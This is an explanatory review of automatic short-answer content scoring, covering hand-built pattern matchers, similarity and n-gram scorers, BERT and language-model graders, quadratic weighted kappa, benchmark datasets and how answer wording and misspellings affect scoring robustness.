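# Automatic Scoring of Short Answers: Robustness to Student Wording and to Gaming

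## How does a computer score the content of a short answer?

In automatic content scoring, also called automatic short answer grading, a computer program marks short written answers for the correctness of their ideas. The answers range from a single phrase to a paragraph, and spelling, grammar and style do not affect the mark. Automatic essay scoring, which goes back to Ellis Page's work in the 1960s, uses different criteria. The Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a pair of public competitions held in 2012, supplied data for both tasks, and *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (2024) describes how the marking rules differ. The essay rules give credit for correct spelling and grammar, logical organisation and smooth transitions, while the short-answer rules give credit for specific pieces of information, regardless of grammar and spelling.

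Scores from automatic content scorers have counted towards real test results for years. Higgins, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Is getting the right answer just about choosing the right words?*, mention that Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor marked science answers in Maryland's state test and that c-rater, a program from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), was used in another state assessment. Less formally, teachers already mark student work with general-purpose language models, according to Hardy (2026) in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*.

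### A question and its marks

Sukkarieh and Blackmore (2009), in *c-rater*, print a biology question that asks students to identify two common ways the body maintains homeostasis (a steady internal state) during exercise. The rubric, meaning the written rules that say what earns each mark, lists three acceptable ideas:

- sweating
- dilation of blood vessels
- increased circulation rate

Two or more of these earn 2 points, one earns 1, and anything else earns 0. Reference answers, which are model answers for comparison, accompany the rubric. For example, "to release moisture" is a reference answer for sweating, and "rate of blood flow increases" is one for circulation.

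One student answer explains that the body does this "by releasing water and usually by increasing blood flow". A human rater credits the first half as sweating and the second as circulation, so the answer scores 2, even though it never uses the word "sweating". If the student had stopped after "releasing water", it would have scored 1. An answer that said only that the body keeps itself in balance would score 0, because it is true but repeats the question.

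Partial credit can depend on fine distinctions. In *Short Answer Grading Using One-shot Prompting and Text Similarity Scoring Model*, Yoon (2023) uses an ASAP question that asks students to name three pieces of information missing from the written procedure for an acid-rain experiment. One student asked for the start and end times, the amount of vinegar, and the size of each sample. Yoon gave credit for the amount of vinegar but not for the times or the sample sizes.

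### Patterns written by hand

Early content scorers relied on people to anticipate what students would write, which was hard. In *Automatic marking of short, free text responses*, Sukkarieh, Pulman and Raikes found that students' answers in GCSE biology, a school examination in England, expressed creditworthy ideas in many different wordings, some unconventional.

Leacock and Chodorow (2003) first described ETS's c-rater, the best-documented system of this kind. In the 2009 version, a person writes model sentences for each idea in the rubric, picks out the words an answer must contain, and lists acceptable substitutes for them. For "to release moisture", the list includes "discharge" for "release" and "water" or "wetness" for "moisture", so "releasing water" can match. The software corrects the spelling in the student's answer, parses each sentence to find the subject and object of each verb,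 replaces pronouns with the nouns they stand for, and reduces words to their base forms. A matching program, Goldmap, then compares every sentence of the answer with every model sentence and computes the probability that the student's sentence expresses the idea. If the probability is 0.5 or above, the idea counts as present. The software then uses the scoring guide to assign points for the ideas it found.

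The parsing matters when a response has the right words in the wrong relation. Sukkarieh and Blackmore give the model sentence "Peter threw the ball" and a misspelled response that amounts to "Peter was thrown by the ball". The response contains every required word, but Peter and the ball have swapped roles. The probability is 0.37, so there is no match.

Such a system gets its subject knowledge from the person who built the model, with help from thesauruses. Goldmap's paraphrase rules came from 1,000 sentence pairs that people had labelled as matching or not. In *Automating Model Building in c-rater*, Sukkarieh and Stoyanchev (2009) report that building a model by hand took 12 hours per question on average, and they automated most of the work. Unforeseen synonyms still caused failures, as did spelling mistakes that the corrector missed.

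### Comparison with a reference answer

A similarity-based scorer needs much less preparation. It computes how similar the student's answer is to one or more reference answers and gives credit if the similarity is above some threshold.

Horbach and Zesch (2019), in *The Influence of Variance in Learner Answers on Automatic Content Scoring*, give the reference answer "Voltage is the difference in electrical states between two terminals." One student wrote that voltage "is the difference in electrial stat between terminals". Another wrote that it is "the measurement between the electrical states" of a battery's positive and negative terminals. The simplest measure of similarity is word overlap, calculated here as the number of words an answer shares with the reference divided by the number of different words in the two combined. The first answer shares 7 of 12 words, a similarity of 0.58, and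 the second shares 7 of 17, a similarity of 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the first student passes and the second fails, mostly because the second wrote a longer sentence with different words.

Better measures draw on outside knowledge of language. WordNet, a hand-built database of word relations, can link "present" to "gift", and statistics from large text collections can link words that appear in similar contexts. More recent scorers use sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network produces so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. Yoon used a language model to extract the part of the answer that addressed each sub-question, then compared its embedding with those of stored right and wrong answers. Each part earned credit only if the most similar stored answer was right and the similarity was above 0.5.

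The scorer therefore takes facts about the subject from the reference answer and facts about paraphrase from the outside resource. Because it models the relation between a student's answer and the reference answer, a teacher can in principle write a new question with a reference answer and start marking at once.

### Learning from marked answers

An instance-based scorer is trained on answers to the same question that people have already marked, often a thousand or more, so it can work without the reference answer.

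The classic approach uses n-grams, which are runs of *n* neighbouring words or characters. Horbach and Zesch used runs of one to three words and two to four characters. The program lists the n-grams in the marked answers and represents each answer as a row of numbers showing which n-grams it contains. A standard learning algorithm, the classifier, then finds the n-gram weights that best reproduce the human marks. To score a new answer, the program builds the same kind of row and applies the weights. Character n-grams give some protection against misspelling. For example, four of the six four-letter runs in "electrial" also occur in "electrical".

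In Horbach and Zesch's illustration, "electrical states" becomes a sign of a right answer about voltage and "battery" a sign of a wrong one. The second student's answer above contains both. For a question about the power source in an experiment, the signs would reverse. The system's knowledge comes entirely from the marked answers and applies only to the question they were written for. Madnani, Cahill and Loukina point out in a chapter of Yaneva and von Davier's *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment* (2023) that a testing company may therefore need to train a new model for each new question.

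From about 2019, researchers replaced the n-gram lists with transformers such as BERT, which are neural networks already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. They represent each word using the words on both sides of it. Fine-tuning continues the training on marked answers, with one output for each possible mark. The input may include the question and a reference answer as well as the student's text. The first training covers language in general, so the model still needs marked answers to learn how to score a particular question. Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, fine-tuned a Hebrew BERT model on the answers of 669 Israeli high-school students to two biology questions, with a separate classifier for each of the ten rubric points on each question.

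### Language models as graders

A language-model grader is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, given plain-language instructions, called a prompt, to mark an answer. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues built their prompt from a role for the model, a description of the task, scoring instructions for one rubric point, and a few marked examples. For the costlier models, they included five answers that met the point and five that did not. They ran each prompt three times per answer and took the majority verdict. Marking 304 answers this way with two leading models cost about $1,000.

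The model gets the marking standard from the rubric and the examples. No one adjusts its weights for the question, and its knowledge of biology and English comes from its original training. The student's answer goes into the same text input as the examiner's instructions.

*Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid method. It combines the question, a sample solution, the student's answer and the rubric's description of every mark into one text, then runs a language model over it once, without generating text. A small added component computes a number for each mark, and the student gets the mark with the highest number. Because the rubric's marks are part of the input, the same scorer can handle a question with three possible marks and another with four.

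### Measuring agreement

Researchers judge a scorer by how closely its marks agree with a human's. A plain percentage of matching marks has two faults: a program can reach a respectable figure by giving everybody the commonest mark, and a miss by two points counts the same as a miss by one. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) deals with both. It became the customary measure after ASAP adopted it. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to this one:

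$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad d_{ij} = \left(\frac{i-j}{k-1}\right)^2$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of answers that the human marked $i$ and the machine marked $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if both gave each mark as often as they actually did, but assigned the marks to answers at random. The scale has $k$ marks, and $d_{ij}$ is the penalty for a disagreement. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

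On a scale of 0 to 2, $k$ is 3, so a one-point miss costs ¼ and a two-point miss costs 1. Take ten invented answers:

| | Machine: 0 | Machine: 1 | Machine: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Human: 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Human: 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Eight of the ten marks match. The two one-point misses each have a weight of ¼, so the numerator is 2 × ¼ = 0.5. Human and machine each gave four 0s, three 1s and three 2s, so chance would put 4 × 3 ÷ 10 = 1.2 answers in the top right cell. Similar sums for the other cells bring the weighted total to 3.45, so QWK is 1 − 0.5/3.45, or about 0.86. If the two misses were instead a 0 that the machine marked as 2 and a 2 that it marked as 0, eight marks would still match and the totals would be the same, but the numerator would rise to 2 and QWK would fall to 0.42.

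### The datasets and the results on them

Four collections of marked answers recur in this research.

| Dataset | Questions | Answers | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP-SAS | 10, in science, biology and English | 23 to 59 words on average, depending on the question | 0–2 or 0–3 |
| SciEntsBank | 197, from 15 areas of science | one or two sentences | five labels, from "correct" to "non-domain" |
| Beetle | 56, on basic electricity and electronics | one or two sentences | the same five labels |
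| Powergrading | 10, from US immigration exams | 2 to 8 words on average, depending on the question | right or wrong |

ASAP-SAS is the short-answer half of the 2012 competition. US state education departments contributed the answers, which come from Grade 10 except for one question from Grade 8. The dataset has rubrics but no reference answers. Two people scored each answer, and their QWK ranged from 0.74 to 0.97 across the questions. Higgins and colleagues remark that some of these figures are higher than in earlier studies, and that it is unclear whether the two raters always worked independently. The 256 competing teams had about nine weeks to build scorers. The winner, Luis Tandalla, added many handwritten patterns to a model trained on words, and averaged a QWK of 0.747. The next four prize-winners relied mainly on which words and character strings occurred, and scored within 0.02 of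 him.

SciEntsBank and Beetle come with reference answers. Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues (2013), in *SemEval-2013 Task 7*, built a public competition on the two datasets, with test sets that differ progressively more from the training data. "Unseen answers" are new answers to questions in the training data. "Unseen questions" are new questions on familiar topics. "Unseen domains", available only for SciEntsBank, are questions from areas of science that the training data left out. On a measure of correct labelling that runs from 0 to 1, one entry, CoMeT, fell from 0.60 on unseen SciEntsBank answers to 0.30 on unseen questions. A simple word-overlap baseline scored 0.40 on the same questions.

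The short answers in *Powergrading* (Basu, Jacobs and Vanderwende) are among the easiest to score. The paper collected them from 698 people, using questions such as which economic system the United States has.

On ordinary answers to familiar questions, training on marked answers has a clear advantage. Yoon compared methods on four ASAP science and biology questions where two human raters reached a QWK of 0.96. BERT, fine-tuned on 5,226 marked answers, reached 0.88. The similarity-based method reached 0.73 with 64 marked answers and many unmarked ones. The same method reached only 0.48 with an off-the-shelf embedding model and no adaptation, and was right less often than a program that scored every answer 0.

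Language-model graders have a mixed record. Hardy pooled 890 results on ASAP-SAS and found that GPT-style models agreed with human marks less well than BERT-style ones. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 did worse than the 2012 baselines. Those models are now old, and results also depend on the subject. On school mathematics, *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) reports a QWK of 0.951 for GPT-5. In the same comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 got 0.808 but matched the human mark exactly only 53.9% of the time, which illustrates how lightly QWK penalizes near misses. On the Hebrew biology answers, Gurin Schleifer and colleagues found that a second human agreed most closely with the expert, followed by the fine-tuned BERT models, then GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

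### False rejection and false acceptance

A scorer can make two kinds of error. False rejection is marking a right answer as wrong, as when "releasing water" earns no credit as a description of sweating. The student has often worded the answer in an unusual way. False acceptance is marking a wrong answer as right, which is the error that anyone gaming the scorer tries to cause. QWK doesn't distinguish between the two, because it penalizes a 2 marked as 0 as much as a 0 marked as 2.

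Moving the threshold mostly trades one error for the other, and sometimes no threshold works well. If the threshold for the voltage question drops to 0.4, the second student passes. But inserting "not" into the reference answer produces an answer that denies the correct definition and still has a word overlap of 10 out of 11, or 0.91, with the original, which is higher than either student's.

High average agreement is weak evidence about either error when the answers that cause it are rare. Averages can conceal errors even on ordinary answers. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues found that their automatic scorers did very well on completely right and completely wrong answers but much worse on partly right ones, while the second human did about equally well on all three. Errors on unusual answers are even harder to detect. Suppose a human scores 1,000 answers on a 0–2 scale and gives 400 zeros,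 300 ones and 300 twos. Ten of the twos use wording that is new to the scorer, and it gives all ten a 0. If every other mark matches, QWK is still 0.97, which would be considered excellent.

Gamed answers get even less weight, since an ordinary test set may contain none. Two people scored every ASAP answer, and nothing suggests that the students were writing to fool a program. Higgins and colleagues noted in 2014 that surface features, such as length or the presence of certain words, predict marks well as long as they go along with knowledge of the subject. Once test-takers start studying the test for easy ways to gain marks, they will write answers that have these features without the knowledge.

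## Why do differently worded answers make scoring harder?

The simplest content scorer is a list of earlier answers and the marks people gave them. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, introduced one in 2018. *Operational Automatic Scoring of Text Responses in 2016 ePIRLS* (Shin, Andersen and colleagues) reports that PISA's scorer marks a new answer only if at least five earlier answers match it character for character and all have the same mark. In 2018 it marked about a quarter of the written answers. People marked the rest, which had too few exact matches or matches with conflicting marks.

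Other scorers can mark answers in new wording, but varied wording makes their task harder too. A similarity-based scorer must match different words for the same idea, and an instance-based scorer needs enough marked examples of each phrasing.

### Ideas, expression and spelling

Horbach and Zesch separate variation in students' ideas from variation in how students express them.

A question can have several right answers. One Powergrading question asks for a US state that borders Mexico, and California, Arizona, New Mexico and Texas are all correct. Those four are easy to list, but wrong answers are a bigger problem because there are so many ways to be wrong. When asked to name the economic system of the United States, many people who got it wrong mentioned democracy or the dollar, but others made mistakes that hardly anyone else made. Reference answers are little help with wrong answers,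 since most datasets supply only correct examples. An instance-based scorer can learn common misconceptions from marked answers, but a rare one may not be in its training data.

Students with the same idea may choose different words. The reference answer about voltage describes a "difference" in electrical states, but one student wrote "measurement". Word overlap gives no credit for this substitution. A similarity-based scorer can give credit only if it has outside information that the two words are related. Relatedness is a loose guide to correctness, since a measurement isn't a difference and a strict physics teacher might object. An instance-based scorer doesn't need this information if "measurement" appears in enough answers that people have marked right.

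The other student's "electrial stat" is a spelling variation. A program that compares whole words treats a misspelling as a different word. In practice this may matter less than one would expect. Horbach and Zesch cite earlier experiments in which students' actual misspellings in ASAP did not lower an n-gram scorer's performance, although large numbers of artificial ones did.

### What makes answers vary

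How much answers vary depends strongly on the question. "Where was Mozart born?" has one right answer and probably few wrong ones besides Vienna, while "What conclusion can you draw from the text?" could produce almost any answer. Horbach and Zesch doubt that content scoring suits the most open questions, such as what a student likes or dislikes about an article, because the way a student expresses an opinion may matter more than the opinion.

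Answers vary less when students can copy the wording from a reading passage. Many do this when the passage states the answer outright, especially if they are still learning the language. Students who have only heard the passage write down what they think they heard, so their spelling varies much more.

Longer answers leave more room for different phrasing and for putting ideas in a different order. *A Large Scale Quantitative Exploration of Modeling Strategies for Content Scoring* (Madnani, Loukina and Cahill, 2017) describes instance-based scorers for 130 school questions in science, mathematics, English and social studies, with over 230,000 marked answers. The scorers used an average of about 46,000 features per question, mostly character n-grams. The number of features depended much more on the length of the answers than on how many there were, because longer answers keep introducing new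 words, while additional answers to the same question mostly repeat words other students have used. With more features, a scorer has more weights to estimate from the same number of marked answers.

Some languages also have more forms of the same word than English does. Where English has "red apple", German has "roter Apfel", "rote Apfel", "roten Apfel" or "roten Apfels", depending on the grammar. An n-gram scorer treats these as different features, so it needs more marked answers to learn them all. Freer word order adds to the problem. Horbach and Zesch warn that methods developed for English might fail completely for Finnish or Turkish, which have even more word forms than German.

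Language learners make more spelling and grammar mistakes than native speakers, which makes their answers vary more, but they also have a smaller vocabulary, use fewer constructions and stay closer to the wording of the question, which makes their answers vary less. A shared background also reduces variation. Germans learning English often write "marmelade" for "marmalade", because the German word is spelled that way, and if a scorer is trained on their answers, the misspelling will appear often enough for the scorer to accept it. If the students come from many countries, each misspelling is rarer and the scorer may never learn to accept it. Students who attended the same lectures and used the same textbook also tend to give similar answers.

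### How many marked answers does a scorer need?

Horbach and Zesch tested whether short answers are easier to score. They trained an n-gram scorer on random samples of marked answers, drew 100 samples of each size, and plotted the average QWK against the sample size. The questions came from four datasets: Powergrading, which has the shortest answers; SciEntsBank; Beetle; and ASAP, which has the longest. On average, the scorer learned shorter answers faster and scored them better. The curves for ASAP and Powergrading were still rising at the end, so more marked answers would probably have helped. The curves for SciEntsBank and Beetle levelled off early, which suggests this kind of scorer had learned most of what it could from those answers.

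Length was clearly not the only influence, because four Powergrading questions whose answers averaged between 3.3 and 4.8 words had very different curves, particularly at small sample sizes. Horbach and Zesch suspect that the balance of marks is partly responsible. If almost everyone gets a question right, a small sample may contain no wrong answers for the scorer to learn from.

Heilman and Madnani (2015), in *The Impact of Training Data on Automated Short Answer Scoring Performance*, measured how much more marked answers improve scoring. They used samples of different sizes from 44 questions to train a similar scorer based on words, word pairs and answer length.

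| Marked answers | Mean QWK | Worst question | Best question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.600 | 0.343 | 0.782 |
| 200 | 0.649 | 0.418 | 0.810 |
| 400 | 0.688 | 0.473 | 0.828 |
| 800 | 0.730 | 0.540 | 0.851 |
| 1,600 | 0.747 | 0.590 | 0.863 |

Each doubling of the number of marked answers raised QWK by about 0.02 to 0.05. The bottom rows average over fewer questions because some questions had as few as 359 marked answers, so the means are not strictly comparable. The differences between questions are at least as striking as the gains. With only 100 marked answers, the scorer did better on the easiest question than on the average question with 1,600.

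Madnani and colleagues found that the number of marked answers had no effect across their 130 questions, but they don't conclude that the number is unimportant. Every question had at least 454 answers, and half had more than about 1,350, so the data didn't cover the small numbers of answers where the learning curve is steepest. They also compared different questions, whereas Heilman and Madnani compared samples of different sizes for the same question. If some questions are much harder to score than others, those differences can easily hide a gain of a few hundredths.

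One way to reduce marking is to group similar answers, have a person mark some in each group, and give the rest of the group the same mark. Zesch, Heilman and Cahill (2015) found in *Reducing Annotation Efforts in Supervised Short Answer Scoring* that such methods work mainly for very short answers and carry over poorly to answers of several sentences, which take the most work to mark.

Horbach and Zesch could not test most of the other causes of variation because they lacked the data. Isolating the effect of language, for example, requires the same questions and similar students in each language. The closest match they knew of was ASAP and a German version of three of its science questions. Scorers did about equally well on both, but the German answers came from paid online workers, who wrote much less than the American students. Horbach and Zesch also had no data for comparing biology with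 literature, reading with listening, or native speakers with learners while holding everything else constant. They suggested using the answers from an international test.

### The same questions in fourteen languages

Shin and colleagues, including Horbach, did this with ePIRLS 2016, a test of online reading for children in their fourth year of school. They had answers to 50 questions from about 67,000 children in 15 countries and regions, who took the test in 14 languages. To measure variation, they drew 100 words at random from all the answers to a question, calculated the proportion that were distinct, and averaged this over 5,000 draws. The measure does not distinguish between synonyms, misspellings and new ideas.

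The results support several of Horbach and Zesch's expectations. Answers to questions that asked children to find a stated fact had a median variation of 0.47, compared with 0.62 to 0.67 for questions that required inference, interpretation or evaluation. Harder questions drew more varied answers. Wrong answers varied most, and the variation among answers that earned one point was about 0.14 lower.

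The researchers then tried two scorers. The first was a looser version of PISA's list that ignored capitals, punctuation, word endings and word order, so "DOg run quick" matched "The dog runs quickly...". It marked an answer only when it had three matching answers with nearly unanimous marks. It marked about a quarter of the answers, 97% of them correctly. When variation rose by 0.1, the share it could mark fell by about 8 percentage points, but its accuracy hardly changed because it left unfamiliar answers for people to mark. Blank answers inflate its coverage. Among Azerbaijani-speaking children in Georgia, it marked 37.9% of answers, but 33.6% were blank.

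The second scorer marked every answer, using embeddings from XLM-R, a neural network trained on text in about a hundred languages, and a separate classifier for each question in each country and language. Its average QWK was 0.755, with individual questions ranging from 0.476 to 0.966. For this scorer, variation did reduce accuracy, by 2.7 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in variation, or by 1.1 points after allowing for other properties of the questions.

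Variation alone accounted for about 10% of the differences in this scorer's accuracy, so Shin and colleagues' description of it as a "pivotal" factor seems too strong here. Adding the other properties raised that to 73%, and the most important of them was the number of points available. The scorer's accuracy was about 17 percentage points lower on two-point questions than on one-point questions, partly because a scale with more possible scores gives it more ways to choose the wrong one.

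The combination of country and language accounted for 20% of the differences in how varied the answers were, but only 3.5% of the differences in scoring accuracy. However, accuracy can mislead when most answers get the same mark. The Arabic answers from Abu Dhabi were the most varied and had the highest accuracy, 92.7%, but their QWK of 0.747 was slightly below average.

Children who seldom spoke the test language at home gave answers about as varied as those of other children. The two opposite effects of low proficiency may have cancelled each other out, though this measure could not show whether they did. The researchers also could not test whether the scorer was equally accurate for both groups.

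### When human markers disagree

Some of the errors counted against automatic scorers on ePIRLS came from inconsistent human marking. On one question, 48 children gave the same answer, "she kept working hard as a general doctor". Human markers gave 33 of them one point and 15 two points. A program that always gives the same text the same mark can match at most 33 of the 48 human marks, or 69%.

Researchers therefore often treat agreement between two human markers as the upper limit for a machine. Horbach and Zesch give the example of two teachers who agree on 90% of answers, in which case a scorer could be expected to reach 90% at best. This is a useful rule of thumb, but a scorer can exceed it. Suppose two people each mark a right-or-wrong question correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree with each other on 82% of answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while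 a perfect scorer would agree with each of them on 90%.

Padó and Padó (2021), in *Determinants of grader agreement*, point out that a learning program can tolerate some random error in its training marks but may learn and repeat systematic errors. They analysed double-marked answers from six datasets, counting two marks as agreeing if they differed by less than half the available points. By that standard, markers agreed on 96% of Powergrading answers but only 77% of answers from a German programming course.

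Across the datasets, markers agreed less often on long answers and more often on correct ones. Padó and Padó found no significant effect of similarity within a set of answers, although they had expected similar answers to be easier to mark consistently. In tests of subject knowledge, the odds that two markers agreed were about a third higher for typical answers than for unusual ones. For example, one Powergrading question asks for a reason why the original colonists came to America, and one answer was "gold", which the reference answer "economic opportunity" may or may not cover. Among the individual subject-knowledge datasets, only Powergrading clearly showed the difference between typical and unusual answers, so it may not be general. If it is, the marks a scorer learns from are least reliable for unusually worded answers, and when the scorer wrongly rejects one, it may be repeating a human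 marker's mistake.

### Reading, science and language models

In 890 ASAP-SAS results from eight studies, covering all ten questions, Hardy found no sign that machines struggle on the same questions as human markers. The estimated link between human agreement and machine agreement on a question was zero. With only ten questions, the estimate is very uncertain, and a moderate link in either direction remains possible.

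*Interpretability from the Ground Up* (2025) illustrates the mismatch. It reports quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement, for the human markers and for AnalyticScore, a scoring system that uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

| ASAP-SAS questions | Human markers | AnalyticScore |
|---|---|---|
| Science (5) | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Reading, informational texts (3) | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Reading, literature (2) | 0.91 | 0.60 |

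People agreed almost as well on literature as on science, but the machine did much worse on literature. Hardy closely examined one literature question, which asks for a character trait of a girl called Rose and a supporting detail from the story. Human markers reached a QWK of 0.97 on it, the highest for any of the ten questions, while GPT-4 reached 0.50. Some students wrote that Rose was "frustrated" or "caring for her sister". The first is a passing emotion and the second an action, but language models often accepted them as traits. More detailed instructions and the full text of the story made little difference, although Hardy describes these trials as anecdotal. The words in these answers are ordinary, so the difficulty is mostly in deciding whether they express the kind of idea the question asks for.

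Overall, agreement was lower on reading than on science in every version of Hardy's statistical model. The estimated difference means that a scorer with a QWK of 0.76 on science would get about 0.66 on reading.

Hardy's best-known figure is easy to misread. The abstract reports that "decoder-only" models trail encoders by 0.37. Unlike encoders such as BERT, decoder-only models such as GPT process text from left to right and learn by predicting the next word. The 0.37 looks like a difference in QWK, but it isn't one. Before the analysis, Hardy converted every QWK, written $\kappa$, to another scale:

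$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

On this scale, decoder-only models were 0.39 lower. Hardy converted 0.39 itself back, which gives 0.37, but finding the difference in QWK requires converting both scores back and then subtracting. An encoder with a QWK of 0.76 has a *z* of 1.00. Subtracting 0.39 leaves 0.61, which is a QWK of 0.54, so the gap is 0.22. Starting from a QWK of 0.90, the gap would be only 0.11. Hardy advises readers to trust the direction of the estimates but not their size.

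Even the direction is less certain than it is for reading. The decoder effect was negative in all seven versions of the statistical model, but in four of them the margin of error included zero. Also, in Hardy's list of studies, all 320 results for BERT and its relatives came from fine-tuning, while about 490 of the 570 for GPT-style models came from prompting alone. The analysis partly adjusts for training method, but the two groups overlap too little for it to fully separate the effect of a model's design from the effect of training on marked answers.

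Hardy also reports that agreement was best for models with a medium-sized vocabulary. Language models split text into fragments called tokens, and an odd spelling produces unusual tokens. Hardy suggests that a small vocabulary splits children's spellings into too many tokens, while a large one includes tokens that rarely appeared in training. This explanation is tentative because the effect was small and models of the same make tend to have similar vocabulary sizes.

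The published results are also selective. Hardy found 75 studies that had tried pretrained language models on ASAP-SAS, but excluded 65 of them because they left out some of the questions or did not report QWK. Hardy suspects authors tend to drop questions their models score badly.

The models in the meta-analysis range from BERT to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, and include Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Phi and PaLM 2. All are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so the meta-analysis can't show how those would do on the same questions. More recent evidence from other data still favours training on marked answers. *ALICE* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) tested scorers on 16,572 German answers to 112 science and mathematics questions. Language models given instructions but no marked examples generally did worse than trained scorers. The study also trained small decoder-only models to choose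 the rubric level that best fits an answer. Adding the question and a sample solution to the input helped these models more often than it helped BERT-style encoders, whose performance was more likely to drop. A decoder-only design is therefore not necessarily a handicap once the model has been trained for the task.

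## Does the score stay the same when only the wording changes?

A student who writes that the body cools down by "releasing water" should get the same credit as one who writes that it "gives off moisture". Researchers can test whether a scorer treats such answers alike by rewording an answer without changing its content and scoring it again. If the content is the same, a different score means that at least one of the two scores is wrong. Measuring agreement with human markers can't test this, because each student in an ordinary test set writes only one version.

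The share of scores that change shows how often the wording made a difference. The average shift (new score minus old) shows whether the new wording raised or lowered scores overall. *Survey on Automated Short Answer Grading with Deep Learning* (2022) listed sensitivity to changes in students' answers as still needing study, and most of the tests with language-model graders date from 2025 and 2026.

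### What an unchanged average can hide

Suppose a researcher rewords 100 answers, and ten scores rise by a point while ten fall by a point. The average change is zero, but a fifth of the students would have received a different score for the same idea.

Maliha and Pramanik (2024), in *Hey AI Can You Grade My Essay?*, tested an essay scorer by running 1,000 essays through Quillbot, a paraphrasing tool, and comparing the average scores of groups of 50 essays before and after. The averages were close, but gains and losses largely cancel out within a group of 50. Maliha and Pramanik also squared each essay's change in score, which prevents this cancelling, and took the resulting mean of 0.34 as a sign of robustness. But if no essay moved by more than a point, that figure would mean that 340 of the 1,000 scores had changed. The scoring scales ranged from 0–3 to 0–60, so a one-point change could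 be a third of the scale or almost nothing.

Wording also affects language models when they answer questions instead of marking them. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, paraphrased factual and mathematical questions and found that overall accuracy usually changed only modestly. But on individual questions, models often switched between right and wrong answers depending on the phrasing, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%.

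A program that gives every answer one point will pass any rewording test, so passing is meaningful only if the scores also change when the content does.

### Scores that change without any rewording

Once trained, an n-gram or BERT scorer gives the same text the same score every time, so if the score changes after rewording, the new wording caused it. Language-model graders usually generate their output partly at random, so their scores can change even when the answer doesn't.

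Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, measured how often language models give the same score when they grade the same answer again. Three models each scored 996 SciEntsBank answers three times. The score was the average of five ratings from 0 to 4, for qualities such as covering the required concepts and avoiding contradictions. Repeat runs gave exactly the same score for 72% of answers with DeepSeek, 41% with Qianwen and 36% with GPT. Most of the differences were small, averaging 0.24 points for GPT, where changing one of the five ratings by a point moves the score by 0.2. A standard reliability statistic, calculated for the average of the three runs, was above 0.97 for all three models, so a model can be very reliable by that measure and still seldom repeat a score exactly.

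Coarser marks also vary between runs. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, mark each SciEntsBank answer ten times. At the strictest setting, a mark was accepted only if all ten runs agreed. They agreed on 85.6% of answers when the model chose between right and wrong, and on 54% when it chose among the dataset's five labels.

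A test of whether rewording changes a language model's marks therefore also needs to re-score a comparison group of unchanged answers. If 15% of marks change when the same answers are scored again and 18% change after rewording, the wording probably accounts for little of the change, though the 18% would look alarming on its own. Most of the studies below don't report how often marks change for unchanged answers.

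### Has the meaning survived?

The test also depends on the new version meaning the same as the old one, and automatic rewording often changes the meaning. Deng and colleagues used software to replace words in SciEntsBank answers with supposed synonyms. One student had correctly written "The motor will go on" about a circuit. The software changed this to "The alarm will go off", and the grader marked it wrong. This counts as a grader failure in the statistics, although the grader was right.

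Another replacement made a clear answer about why topaz is the hardest mineral almost unreadable. The grader rejected the altered answer too, on the grounds that the student had named quartz. Neither version mentions quartz, so this time the grader was also at fault.

Some changes to wording are more likely than others to preserve meaning. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) showed 20 people 30 altered texts each. The alterations were misspellings and other character changes, repeated words, and changes to verb number or tense. On average, people judged that 94% of these texts were understandable and kept their meaning. The study put synonyms, deletions, changes of word order and negation in a separate group that needs monitoring. Negation belongs in a different test because it calls for a different score.

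Checking every text by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers increasingly use a language model for part of it. For *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how well models answer altered benchmark questions, experts checked 35 examples of each kind of alteration on each benchmark to see whether the original answer key still applied. GPT-5 then checked 2,400 examples in the same way and found only five where the key no longer applied.

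Rewritten student answers probably need a stricter check than rewritten benchmark questions. Dropping a detail from a question usually doesn't change its answer, but a short answer's only point may depend on a single word. "Blood flow increases" earns credit in the homeostasis question from the c-rater paper, while "blood flow changes" might not. A language model can also improve an answer by replacing a vague phrase with the correct scientific term, in which case the score should rise. The best check is probably to have a person mark both versions against the rubric without knowing which is the original.

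### Misspellings

Spelling is the simplest case, since a misspelled word normally keeps its meaning. In *The Influence of Spelling Errors on Content Scoring Performance*, Horbach, Ding and Zesch (2017) checked 200 ASAP answers by hand and found mistakes in about 3% of the words. They then trained scorers on the ASAP questions, some with word n-grams only and some with character n-grams as well.

Correcting the spelling in the test answers made almost no difference to agreement with human marks. Whether a program or a person made the corrections, QWK stayed at 0.68 with character n-grams and 0.66 without. Because QWK is calculated across all the answers, the scores of individual answers may still have changed in ways that cancelled out.

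The effect was probably small for two reasons. About half of the test answers contained no detected misspellings, and some misspellings were common enough for a scorer to learn. For example, "streched" appeared 117 times in the answers to one question about stretching plastics.

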